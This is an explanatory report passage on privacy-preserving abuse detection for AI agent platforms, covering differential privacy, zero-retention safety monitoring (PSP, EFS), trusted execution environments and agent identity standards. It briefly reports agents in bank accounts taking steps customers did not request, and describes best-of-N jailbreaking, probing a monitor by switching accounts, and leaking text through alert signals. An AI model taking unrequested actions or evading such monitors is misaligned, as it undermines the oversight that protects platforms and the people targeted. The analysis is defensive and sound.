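Removing names and hiding small groups may work well in practice, but neither gives a provable limit on what an attacker can learn. Differential privacy does, by adding randomness to an analysis so that no single record can greatly change the result. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, applied it to summaries of chatbot conversations at Google. (Kairouz, one of the researchers behind the attack on Clio, also worked on Urania.)

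Suppose x and x′ are two collections of data that are identical except that one contains an extra record. M is the randomised analysis, and E is any set of possible results, such as all reports that mention parcel fees. The analysis satisfies differential privacy if, for every such pair and every E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of a result, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance beyond that limit. Lower values mean stronger privacy. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, one record can change a probability by at most a factor of e, or about 2.7. If a report has a 10% chance of mentioning parcel fees without a certain conversation, including that conversation could raise the chance to at most 27%.

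Urania's differential privacy guarantee applies to each conversation separately, not to a user or an organisation as a whole. With δ = 0, one person's ten conversations can together change the probability of any output by a factor of up to e^(10ε), or about 22,000 when ε = 1. A business whose agent handles thousands of conversations would get almost no formal protection. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users to future work.

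Urania follows roughly the same steps as Clio but adds random noise in several places. It calculates cluster centres with a noisy version of k-means, then adds noise to each cluster's size before dropping the small clusters. For each sampled conversation, a language model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and selects the most common keywords. The model that writes the description receives only these keywords, so it can't quote a conversation.

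The noise greatly reduces the detail. Liu and colleagues measured how well Urania's topics matched those of a simplified Clio without formal privacy protection. Between the weakest and strongest privacy settings they tested, the overlap fell from 0.723 to 0.078 and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. When a language model compared the two systems' summaries, it chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time, but when it scored them separately, both averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

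Even the strongest privacy setting gave a fairly weak formal guarantee. The privacy losses of the steps add up to a total ε of about 5, which allows one conversation to change the probability of a given output by a factor of up to about 148. For the weakest setting, the total is about 17, which allows a factor of up to about 24 million.

A weak privacy guarantee can still stop some attacks. Annamalai and colleagues tested their attack on a version of Urania with ε = 25, which allows one record to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 72 billion. Only 15% to 51% of the attacker's confident answers were correct, because the noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in a summary. At ε = 50, 58% to 100% were correct. The same noise could lead an abuse investigator to look for a scam that doesn't exist.

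### What a privacy guarantee hides

A guarantee that one customer's data barely affects the output protects honest and dishonest customers equally. Suppose a platform extends differential privacy to whole customers and uses the analysis to raise an alert when it detects abuse. With δ = 0, the definition implies that

recall ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate

Here the false-alarm rate is the probability of an alert if the one abusive customer's data were absent. With ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, recall can't exceed 2.7%. The detector in the earlier example had a recall of 95% at the same false-alarm rate, which would require an ε of at least 4.6. A better model can't raise this limit, because any analysis that reliably responds to one customer's data reveals something about that customer.

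Widespread abuse is much easier to detect. If the analysis counts each account once and ε = 1, the noise typically changes the count by one or two. The platform couldn't tell whether one account or none was sending parcel-fee texts, but 80 accounts would be obvious. If the guarantee instead covered each operator, and the platform knew that the 80 accounts belonged to one fraudster, it would have to limit their combined effect on the count to that of a single customer, and the noise would hide them too.

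A minimum cluster size creates the same conflict, even without added noise. If Clio requires 25 accounts in a cluster, it will drop a scam that sends all 40,000 of its texts from one account.

The platform also can't suspend anyone based on a count. To find the 80 accounts, it has to go back to records that identify them, and the privacy guarantee for the published summary doesn't cover that search. It could instead use the summary to train a classifier for parcel-fee scams and run it on every customer's new requests. The classifier could also catch a fraudster with a single account, but only after someone else had run a similar scam widely enough for the platform to notice.

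## Detecting patterns when the customer holds the data

Comparing sessions over time requires someone to store the text. Under a zero data retention (ZDR) contract, the model provider promises not to store it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic arrived at similar compromises, in which the customer stores the text and the provider's software searches it for signs of misuse.

Like ZDR itself, this matters most for businesses that run their own agents and for agent platforms that rent a model.

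### The dispute over 30 days of data

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days whenever a business used its strongest models, even if the business had a zero-data-retention contract. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored text. If an automated system flagged a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access.

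Customers with ZDR had to switch on retention or stay with older models. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, the generally available model under the new rule, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a DeepLearning.AI article. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, adds that Microsoft restricted internal use of the new models and some banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt them.

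Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not follow, and on August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which would look for patterns across conversations while letting customers keep ZDR. The Wall Street Journal saw this as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

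On September 1 Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable models with ZDR. Anthropic still said it needed stored data to detect patterns, but it no longer insisted on storing the data itself. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks spent months working with Anthropic on who would hold the data and the keys, and when a human could look at the data.

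Both systems have since reached some customers. OpenAI began a phased release of PSP on September 22, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the technology consultancy Convective. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for September, and its documentation now refers customers to an appendix of that paper.

Anthropic released EFS as a public beta in November, as *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November 23. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that eligible customers can use EFS through Anthropic, Amazon or Google, and that a Microsoft version should follow. The 30-day rule remains the default for Anthropic's strongest models.

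### Following one suspicious pattern

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of what PSP should catch. A person asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access or about which security tools might notice an intruder. A security engineer could have a good reason to ask either question, but together they may be preparation for a break-in.

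Under Anthropic's June rule, either Anthropic or the cloud company that supplied the model would have records of both conversations. Automated systems could compare them, and if the systems flagged a problem, an approved reviewer could read both.

PSP stores less because it saves an exchange only if a safety classifier refers it or a sampling policy selects it, according to Convective, which draws on OpenAI's guide for customers. The system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where they expire after 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of where the records are, but no copies. Its software can then examine related records together. If it finds a risk, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category and severity. OpenAI can suspend or restrict the customer based on that information, but its employees can't open the text.

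The selection step could lose part of the pattern. If neither of the two questions looks suspicious enough for a classifier to refer it, the system has to rely on sampling. At a sampling rate of 1%, for example, the chance of saving both would be 1 in 10,000. A campaign of 1,000 harmless-looking requests would leave about ten records, which might be enough to reveal it. OpenAI could keep more evidence of short campaigns by setting a much lower threshold for storing an exchange than for refusing one.

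With EFS, the customer can keep its records in its own cloud account, and Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of them. When the software finds a pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains neither prompts nor answers. The customer's security team can collect the case from storage or feed it into the software it already uses to track threats. To see the two questions, the team has to look in the customer's own records, which no employee of Anthropic or the cloud company can read.

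| | Anthropic's June rule | OpenAI's PSP | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | with Anthropic or the cloud company | in the customer's cloud storage | in the customer's cloud storage, if it chooses |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic, plus the customer if it adds its own | OpenAI, plus the customer if it adds its own | the customer, if it chooses |
| What the software reads | 30 days of prompts and answers | exchanges that a classifier or sampling picks out | a rolling window of traffic |
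| Who gets the alert | Anthropic | the customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | the customer |
| Who may read the text | approved Anthropic reviewers | the customer's staff | the customer's staff |

Amazon and Google also run versions of EFS themselves. In those versions, the data never leave the cloud company's systems, and the cloud company, not Anthropic, operates the safeguards.

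The provider's software has to decrypt text to analyse it, and it can still do so when the customer holds the encryption key, if the customer gives the provider access. Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS*, a guide to customer-managed encryption keys, tells the customer to create a key in its Amazon account and then give Anthropic access to it. Amazon's audit log records every operation that Anthropic performs with the key, so the customer can see when Anthropic uses it. The customer can stop further use by withdrawing access.

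Storage in the customer's account may also offer some legal protection. When a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, OpenAI said the order did not affect zero data retention (ZDR) customers because it had never had their data. It is less clear whether a court could reach records that a customer stores for the provider's software to search.

### When the customer is the attacker

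Houze's two questions could come from someone who stole a company's key, a malicious employee, or a company that is planning the break-in itself.

An alert to the customer works well against the thief, because the security team can replace the stolen key. Anthropic has said that EFS looks for stolen credentials, along with attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. The alert should also help with the employee, whom the company can identify and question, and with an honest customer's agent that starts breaking into databases on its own.

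If the whole company is dishonest, however, the alert goes to the people planning the attack. They can ignore it or use it to test the detector, for example by asking the second question from another account and checking whether a new alert arrives. OpenAI's customers can learn from alerts too, but they can't stop OpenAI from receiving its own signal.

Overall success rates could hide this failure. Suppose a system raises 100 correct alerts, of which 80 concern stolen keys, rogue employees or misbehaving agents, and 20 concern dishonest customers. If honest customers resolve 90% of their alerts, the overall success rate is 72%, even though the system has stopped none of the customer misuse.

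The outcome is better when an agent platform stands between the offender and the model provider. Suppose the sham furniture shop runs its agent on an honest platform that rents Claude with EFS. The platform is Anthropic's customer, so it receives the Safety Case and can suspend the shop. Even if it has promised not to read the shop's text, it could still combine the case with account records and complaints. Several companies that build agents, including Cognition and Factory, have endorsed EFS for use in their own products. Their security teams would be well placed to act on alerts about dishonest customers if they can match each alert to the right customer.

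The customs-fee scam might not raise an alert, though. Anthropic describes EFS as a search for serious misuse, and its published examples are cyberattacks, biology and stolen credentials. Anthropic cites fraud among the abuses it has seen, but a message about a parcel fee is very different from the published examples.

The hidden platform for life scientists, which used ZDR to conceal its users' requests, illustrates both situations. If EFS had been in place and the operator had been the customer, alerts about the platform's users would have gone to the operator, which could have discarded them. An honest ZDR partner could have cut off the same users after receiving an alert. The classifier that actually exposed the platform needed no stored history, and its result went to Anthropic.

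Storing records in separate customers' accounts also makes it harder to detect an attack that is spread across them. An attacker with keys from five customers could leave records of only a fifth of the attack in each customer's storage. Both companies want to catch misuse spread over several accounts, but neither company's announcement specifies whether its software compares records that different customers hold. The provider can still link the accounts by their connections or timing, but to match the content it would have to combine information from all five stores, which some of the customers may have forbidden. If some of the accounts use Amazon's version of EFS and others use Google's, the evidence is also split between two cloud companies.

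### Deciding who gets the option

Providers can try to keep dishonest customers out of these arrangements. OpenAI must approve a customer for ZDR. According to the EFS sign-up page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, Anthropic uses a form to check applicants' eligibility, and completing it doesn't guarantee access. The businesses Anthropic consulted about the design included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally important, few of which are likely to be fronts for a text-message scam.

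Like other identity checks, eligibility checks establish who the customer is but can't show what it will do. They also make the remaining alerts less likely to be correct. The detector in the first example had a precision of about 9% when 12 of the platform's 12,000 agents were abusive. If eligibility checks kept out 10 of the 12 abusive agents and none of the honest ones, the precision would fall below 2%. There would be much less misuse, which matters most, but the provider would have even less reason to act on an alert without other evidence.

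A provider can also limit what customers do with the option. Anthropic's *Covered Models* restricts the temporary ZDR arrangement to eligible customers' "own internal business applications". The hidden platform would have broken that condition because it served outsiders. The provider can partly enforce the condition without reading the requests. If a company with 40 employees sends requests around the clock on behalf of 3,000 users, it probably isn't using the model only internally.

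But restricting an agent to internal users doesn't limit whom it affects. The furniture fraudster could be the only user of an internal application that texts 40,000 strangers. A better restriction for agents would also cover what they can reach. A bank might get full privacy for an agent that summarises its own contracts, but accept some provider monitoring of an agent that contacts the public.

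The restriction would also shut out honest companies that build products on Claude. Anthropic has made exceptions for some of them, letting them extend ZDR to their own eligible business customers on agreed terms, and it is working to support such products under EFS. Each exception requires Anthropic to trust another company's checks. An offender who finds a company that checks less carefully can keep their access, as the scientists did through ZDR partners.

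### A minimum signal to the provider

The remaining option is to send the provider a safety signal, a short automated notice that gives the type and severity of suspected misuse without the content. OpenAI has built this into PSP. Anthropic can still learn about individual dangerous requests from the classifier results it keeps under older ZDR agreements, and its real-time classifiers also cover customers on the temporary arrangement. In its EFS announcement, Anthropic says that flags for longer patterns go to the customer, and doesn't mention receiving a copy.

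A signal can reveal very little about an honest customer's business. If there were 16 categories and 4 levels of severity, each signal would have 64 possible values and carry at most 6 bits of information. The provider would know that an account had triggered an alert for intrusion at the highest severity, but not which software the questions concerned.

The provider could still learn a lot by combining the signal with its other records. Suppose two accounts each trigger three severe intrusion alerts in a week. One belongs to a security company that has been a customer for years, and the provider could reasonably start by calling the company. The other was opened on Monday, paid for with a virtual card, and connects through a network that a banned customer used. Its owner may be the attacker, so the provider would do better to restrict the account before making contact.

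Disputes are harder to settle because the provider can't check the text. OpenAI lets customers share records when they appeal, but a dishonest customer could share only the harmless ones. If OpenAI's index contained a hash of each stored record, OpenAI could tell whether the customer had changed a record or left one out.

Customers also control the storage, so they may be able to destroy the evidence. PSP requires them to configure it to keep records for the full 30 days. A customer that breaks this rule or withdraws its key could stop the software from finding patterns. The provider can then refuse further requests until the records are available again. It should allow some time for repairs, since an honest company can also misconfigure its storage.

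OpenAI has two fallback arrangements for customers from whom it withdraws zero data retention. Under Private Retention, it stores content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and no human reviews the logs unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, staff may also read content that classifiers flag. Either arrangement would keep the records out of a dishonest customer's hands, but OpenAI must first give written notice, which would warn an offender. A platform could reduce this problem by starting new customers on private retention on its own servers and offering customer-controlled storage only after a period of honest use.

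### Proving what the software does

Customers have to trust the provider's description of its monitoring software. They can't see whether it sends back only a category and a severity, or whether an engineer could copy the text while the software is reading it. Encryption in storage doesn't prevent such copying, because the software needs the decrypted text.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a computer that keeps a program's memory separate from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the people who run it. It can also support remote attestation, which lets an outsider check which program is inside. A customer could use attestation to decide whether to unlock its records:

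1. The provider gives the customer, or an auditor, the monitoring program to inspect. The customer records the program's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. When the program starts inside the TEE, the hardware calculates the hash of what it has loaded. It signs the result with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The customer's key service checks the signature and compares the two hashes.
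4. If they match, the service releases the decryption key to that program. A program with any other hash gets nothing.

In *Private AI* (2026), Sun and Guzzo, two TikTok employees, present this combination of isolation and signed reports as a way to protect prompts from the service's staff and from infrastructure companies.

Attestation proves that a known program is running on genuine hardware, but not that the program is harmless. With the 64-value signals in the earlier example, a monitoring program written to leak data could send out about 750 letters of a customer's text in 1,000 signals. Somebody has to read the code to rule this out, and the customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Attestation also doesn't make the classifier more accurate.

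Running only the monitoring software in a TEE also leaves prompts exposed, because they still pass through ordinary servers when the model answers them. The provider would have to protect those servers too, which is a much larger task. Cryptographic alternatives to TEEs remain very slow. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents a design for running language models in TEEs, cites a system that works on encrypted text without decrypting it but produces only about 0.2 tokens (word fragments) per second, so a 300-token answer would take 25 minutes.

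Both OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed that they use customer-controlled storage, customer-managed keys and automated review. Their announcements of PSP and EFS don't mention TEEs or remote attestation, but there are signs that both companies have worked with the technology. *OpenPcc* lists Anthropic, with Google and Apple, among the companies that have built TEE-based designs for private AI services. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that attestation can support safety checks without routine human access. Neither source is evidence that PSP or EFS uses the technology. According to DeepLearning.AI's comparison, neither company had published an independent audit of its design as of early September.

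Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are especially difficult for abuse detection because the provider may need to change its software within hours of discovering a new kind of attack. Each change produces a new hash, and if every customer has to approve the new version, a dishonest customer can delay it. But if customers accept any version the provider has signed, the provider could sign one that copies their data. A compromise would be to accept signed updates immediately but require the provider to publish every version's hash, so auditors could discover a secret version and demand to see it.

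Inspection also conflicts with secrecy, because honest customers want to know exactly what the software looks for, and offenders would use the same information to evade detection. An independent auditor could examine the full program and publish only its hash and a description of what data it can send out, but customers would then have to trust the auditor.

Some information escapes even if the TEE works perfectly, through leaks called side channels. An announcement of OpenPCC, a standard for confidential AI computing, carried by the Cloud Security Alliance, warns that the timing of requests, payments and other metadata can identify customers. The standard includes a way to make customers anonymous, which would help a patient who wants to ask about an illness in private. On an agent platform, it would also hide the payment and connection records that link the furniture fraudster's 80 accounts.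 A platform that wants to detect misuse can use TEEs to protect the text, but if it also makes its customers anonymous, it loses much of its other evidence.

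## Identifying agents to the services they contact

The courier that takes bookings from the furniture shop's agent keeps its own records, and no privacy contract between the shop and the platform covers them. If a customer's agent makes 3,000 false bookings, the courier has the time and address of every one, but it usually has no name to report because the requests come from a cloud company's IP addresses, which thousands of unrelated programs may also use.

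An agent identifier is a label or credential that shows which agent is acting and who is responsible for it. The courier could include the identifier in a complaint, and the platform could match it to a customer without searching anyone's prompts. The signed label for the complaint channel is a simple example. Researchers and internet companies have proposed several others, which differ mainly in how much information they reveal and who vouches for that information.

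### What an identifier should say

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues leave three choices to the identifier's designer: which of an agent's outputs carry it, who can see it, and whether it identifies the particular agent or only shows that an agent was involved. A notice that a message is automated may make its target more cautious, but the platform needs to know which agent sent the message to find the customer.

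The identifier can also lead to an "agent card", which might list safety tests of the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies responsible for it. In one of the paper's examples, a regulator receives reports that an agent is running financial scams. The regulator takes the identifier from the transactions, finds the matching card, and asks the company that hosts the agent to investigate or shut it down.

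*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt et al., 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. A model's name would not help the courier tell the honest shop from the sham one, because both may run on the same model. The paper describes IDs as most warranted for systems that could have a large impact, for example by making payments or contacting real people. The customs-fee agents contact 40,000 people, so they might have 40,000 IDs under this scheme, and the platform would need a table linking those IDs to one customer.

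The customer would supply much of the card's content, and a fraudster would describe the customs-fee texts as delivery notices. The platform can vouch for some facts, such as the age of the account and the list of connected tools. A useful card would separate those facts from the customer's claims about itself.

A hosted agent's requests leave through the platform's servers, so the customer can't simply remove the identifier. But the customer can connect the agent to their own server and have that server contact the outside service. The identifier would then reach the customer's server but not the service. People who run downloadable models on their own machines can leave out the identifier.

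### One signed request

A courier also needs to know that an identifier is genuine, since anyone can put another company's name in a request. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for signing automated programs' requests to websites. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general 2024 standard for signing web traffic, and works much like DKIM does for email.

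Suppose the platform owns the web address agents.example, the courier owns courier.example, and the shop's agent wants to book a delivery for Saturday.

1. **Publish a key.** The platform generates a secret key and a matching public key. It puts the public key in a file at a fixed location on its own website. No authority has to approve this, so registering a key means no more than publishing it.
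2. **Sign the request.** The platform's software assembles a short text, shown in the table below, and uses the secret key to calculate a signature for it. It adds three lines to the booking request: the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and the address where the public key can be found.
3. **Look up the key.** The courier's server fetches the file from that address and picks out the right key. It keeps a copy, so it doesn't have to fetch the file again for every booking.
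4. **Verify.** The server rebuilds the short text from the request it received and checks it against the signature with the public key. The check fails if anyone has changed a signed part.

| Part of the signed text | Value in this example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | courier.example | prevents reuse at another company |
| Key address | agents.example | tells the courier where to find the key |
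| Start and end of validity | 10:00 and 10:01 | limits reuse |
| Key fingerprint | a hash of the public key | picks out the right key from the file |
| Tag | web-bot-auth | marks what kind of signature this is |

If the platform's website is down, the courier can't complete the check on a request. Meunier and Major advise treating the request as unverified rather than invalid, because the failure reveals nothing about the sender.

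A courier that looks up stored keys by fingerprint alone could blame an honest platform for a spammer's request. Suppose a spammer publishes a key at spam.example and sends the courier an ordinary signed request, so the courier stores the key. The spammer then signs a second request with the same key but gives the key's address as agents.example, which belongs to the platform. The courier finds the stored key, the signature passes, and the platform gets the complaint. The platform couldn't detect this, because the courier would never have fetched the platform's key file. The draft therefore requires the courier to match the address and the key together.

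### What the signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a key published at agents.example signed the listed parts of the request. If the courier knows which company owns that address, it can complain to that company. The signature doesn't show whether the agent's purpose is honest or whether anybody authorised the booking.

The standard also doesn't stop an offender from abandoning one web address and setting up another. It is meant for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". This weakness matters less when a platform signs for its customers, because a banned customer can open a new account but can't easily replace the platform's address.

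The minimal version of the signature also covers only the recipient, not the booking, so anyone who copies it can attach it to a different request to the same courier, such as a cancellation, until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Singh (2026), in *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth*, reports using a default of 60 seconds in an independent implementation, and found no website that checked for reused signatures.

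A platform that wants to use signed requests as evidence should include a hash of each request's contents in what it signs, which the draft permits but doesn't require. Otherwise a dishonest courier could attach an invented booking to a genuine signature, and the platform couldn't tell from the signature that the booking was false.

### Thousands of customers behind one name

If the platform signs everything as agents.example, the courier cannot tell the 12,000 agents apart. Blocking that address to stop the 12 abusive agents would also block the other 11,988. Singh, who develops a service that publishes keys for many small operators, warns that at least one widely used verification system already treats all the keys at an address as belonging to one agent.

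The simplest remedy is to give each customer a separate address, such as shop4821.agents.example. This works with existing software and lets the courier limit or block one shop. Alternatively, the courier can treat each key at the shared address as a separate agent, but it must then keep longer lists.

A third option is a published card for each agent. In *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026) propose a standard format that gives an agent's identity, purpose, keys and expected request rate. A courier could compare that rate with the agent's actual rate. If the card lists 50 bookings a day and the agent makes 3,000, the courier has a reason to slow it down, whatever the stated purpose.

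Singh would have customers keep their own secret keys, so that a business can move to another host without losing its reputation. But customer-held keys make suspensions slower, because Web Bot Auth has no way to cancel a key at once. The platform can only remove the key from the published file and wait for other companies' copies to expire. The draft's example lets them keep a copy for a day, while Singh's software sets the limit at five minutes. If a suspended fraudster kept sending 40,000 requests a day from another machine, up to 40,000 more could be accepted under the first limit and about 139 under the second. A platform that holds the keys and runs the agents can stop signing immediately. That is probably the better arrangement for new customers, who have little reputation to take with them.

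### Proof of permission

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes credentials that show who gave an agent its authority and how far that authority extends. The proposal builds on OAuth, the standard that lets a budgeting app read somebody's bank account without knowing the password. The app receives a token, a piece of data that grants limited access and can expire.

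The scheme uses three tokens: one from a login service that identifies the person, one that describes the agent, and a delegation token that the person issues to link the other two and set limits. For example, the honest shop's owner might authorise the agent to text only people who have placed an order, and to send no more than 100 texts a day. A text-message service that checked the token could refuse the 101st message of the day.

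The token would also help distinguish the four possible causes of a harmful action. If the agent tried to send 40,000 texts against a limit of 100, it may have malfunctioned or followed planted instructions. If the token allowed 40,000, the owner would find it hard to blame the agent, though a thief might have issued the token from a stolen account. A dishonest owner will authorise whatever the scam requires, so the token mostly limits agents that exceed their orders and makes it harder for owners to deny what they authorised.

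Agents can also pass work to other agents. If the shop's agent hires a marketing agent on another platform to send the texts, the text-message service deals only with the marketing agent. *AI Identity*, a survey of standards (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), explains that each handover should narrow the permissions. OAuth handles a single handover well, but the survey found no deployed standard for verifying a longer chain. Without one, each platform has to pass the complaint about the texts back to the platform before it.

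Payment companies have versions of both ideas. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses signed web requests to let a merchant recognise a Visa-approved agent and the shopper behind it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced a month earlier, concentrates on permission. The buyer signs a "mandate" that either approves a particular basket of goods or sets conditions under which the agent may buy later, and the merchant and the payment companies can keep it as evidence in a dispute. Visa's signature helps most when somebody impersonates an approved agent, while Google's mandate helps most when a buyer denies approving a purchase. Neither would expose the customs-fee scam, in which the merchant is the fraudster and the target willingly approves the payment.

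### OpenAI's safety identifiers

The simplest identifier already in use goes to the model's supplier rather than to the service the agent contacts. OpenAI recommends, but doesn't require, that businesses building on its models attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a label of up to 128 characters that stays the same for each end user.

Suppose an app has 10,000 users and one of them keeps asking how to make a dangerous chemical. OpenAI can first delay that person's answers while it runs extra checks. If it is highly confident that the person has broken its rules, it can block that person's label without affecting the other 9,999 users. If the app doesn't label its users, OpenAI sends the organisation a warning, and if the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the whole app's access to the model.

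A block is a blunt penalty even for one person, because OpenAI says it can't currently unblock a label. OpenAI also currently applies these restrictions only to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, so the parcel-fee texts wouldn't trigger a block.

OpenAI tells businesses to hash the user's email address or account number so that OpenAI doesn't receive personal details. Hashing an email address offers only weak protection, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match. A business can prevent this by including a secret key in the hash.

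The larger weakness is that the business assigns the labels, and a dishonest business can invent them. If it attaches a new label to each of 2,000 harmful requests, each label appears only once, and blocking a label stops no further requests. OpenAI can still add up the violations across the organisation. It could also notice that almost no label is used twice, which would be odd for a real app, but the offender can avoid this by using 50 invented labels 40 times each.

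An agent platform that uses a model from OpenAI also has to decide whom to label. In the customs-fee scam, the people who reply to the agent are its targets. If the platform labelled them, it could block a victim and leave the sham shop running. It should label the shop, which gives the agent its instructions. When visitors misuse an honest shop's chat window, the platform would need a second label for the visitor. OpenAI's system provides only one label per request, so the platform would have to keep the visitors' labels itself.

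### How many agents identify themselves

Very few agents sign their requests. Arkose Labs, which sells protection against fraud and bots, examined logins, registrations, checkouts and similar steps on its customers' websites from July to September 2026. It found no verified identity in 97.7% of the AI agent sessions it judged legitimate (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*). A website that blocked every agent without a signature would have lost nearly all its legitimate agent traffic.

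In *Most AI Agents Don't Say Who They Are*, Hinton (2026) reports that ChatGPT agent signed 78.4% of its sessions and was the only agent that signed sessions on a large scale. If it signed legitimate sessions at about the same rate, it made up at most about 3% of them (2.3 ÷ 78.4). The overall signing rate therefore depends heavily on a few companies and could rise quickly if one popular agent began to sign.

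Arkose counted only named products as AI agents and classed all other automation, including homemade attack agents, as bots. Its figures therefore mostly cover consumer assistants and provide little information about agents that businesses configure on a hosting platform. Arkose also publishes percentages without the underlying counts, and agents made up only about one in 5,200 of the sessions it protected.

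Without signatures, websites have to guess from behaviour, and the guesses can be poor. Arkose's system rated 96.8% of sessions from an assistant called Instinct as medium or high risk, because Instinct keeps changing its apparent device and network, as attackers do. Arkose linked none of those sessions to an attack. Meta's assistant Muse looks like an ordinary Chrome browser.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, reports that bots posing as AI agents made 414,210 visits to one marketplace to try out stolen passwords. A signature check would catch a bot that falsely claimed to be ChatGPT agent, if the marketplace knew that the real agent signs its requests. But about a fifth of the real agent's sessions are unsigned, so the check would also turn away some honest shoppers.

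Banks have a harder problem, because an agent may log in as the customer. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that major US banks had detected unauthorised outside agents in customers' accounts. Most of the agents had the customer's permission and password, which breaks most banks' rules. Some seemed to take steps the customer hadn't asked for. One bank executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell an agent acting for a customer from one that had got in by itself. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Morgan Stanley said it had not observed "rogue" agents on its platforms.

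An agent that uses the customer's password has no identity of its own for the bank to limit or report. If the agent moves money wrongly, the bank can block the customer but has no identifier for tracing the agent to its host. Several banks have restricted outside agents, and most are allowing, or moving towards, read-only access like that they already give budgeting apps. A delegation token could also allow limited payments, and the bank could cancel the token without changing the customer's password.

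Businesses are often no more careful with their own agents. A survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues found that only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having separate identities, while 45.6% used shared keys for them. When several agents share a key, even a perfect record of its use won't show which agent was responsible.

### The state of the standards

Web Bot Auth is still a draft, adopted by a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The version dated September 1, 2026 expires in March 2027 unless the group replaces it. The draft leaves delegation and chains of agents to later documents. The proposals for agent cards and shared key directories are at an earlier stage.

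Software also lags behind the drafts. In July, Singh found that at least one major verification system accepted only the old format for the key address. The September draft requires senders to use the newer format, so a platform that follows the draft exactly might fail the check at some websites.

Otsuka and colleagues reviewed related standards in April 2026 and found none that covers an agent's identity from its creation through its permissions to its oversight. These are some of their verdicts:

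| Standard or project | What it does | Verdict | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE and WIMSE | give running software short-lived credentials | available | don't cover permissions |
| OAuth 2.0 | grants limited access to an account | partial | can't verify chains of agents |
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | connects models to tools | partial | leaves identity to other standards |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | lets agents find and contact one another | partial | has gaps in consent and in limits on tokens |
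| OpenID's work on agents | adapts login standards | partial | relies on human approvals that agents would outpace |
| NIST concept paper | sets out areas for work | directional | gives no instructions for building anything |

The survey concludes that more engineering alone won't close the gaps, partly because verifying what an agent is doesn't guarantee what it will do. That is a serious obstacle for a bank that wants to know in advance whether an agent is safe. Tracing abuse afterwards requires much less and doesn't have to wait for a complete standard. The courier needs a reliable address for complaints, which existing signatures can provide, and the platform needs to match a code to a customer, which it can do with its own account records.

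Companies may not voluntarily sign their agents' requests, because signing makes them easier to block and unsigned agents can blend in with ordinary browsers. Outside services could encourage signing by giving signed agents higher limits, much as Gmail made authentication a condition of sending mail. Singh points out that such rules can also shut out individuals and small firms that have no website on which to publish a key. A shared directory is meant to give them a place to publish one.

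### Tracing without tracking

A lasting address for each customer, such as shop4821.agents.example, has the same drawback as a single customer code in the complaint channel, because outside companies can use it to combine their records. The combined records could reveal far more about a person whose agent makes doctor's appointments and buys books than about a shop. Chan and colleagues warn in *Visibility into AI Agents* that as agents take over more of people's activities, information about an agent may amount to information about its user, which governments or hosting companies could use for surveillance.

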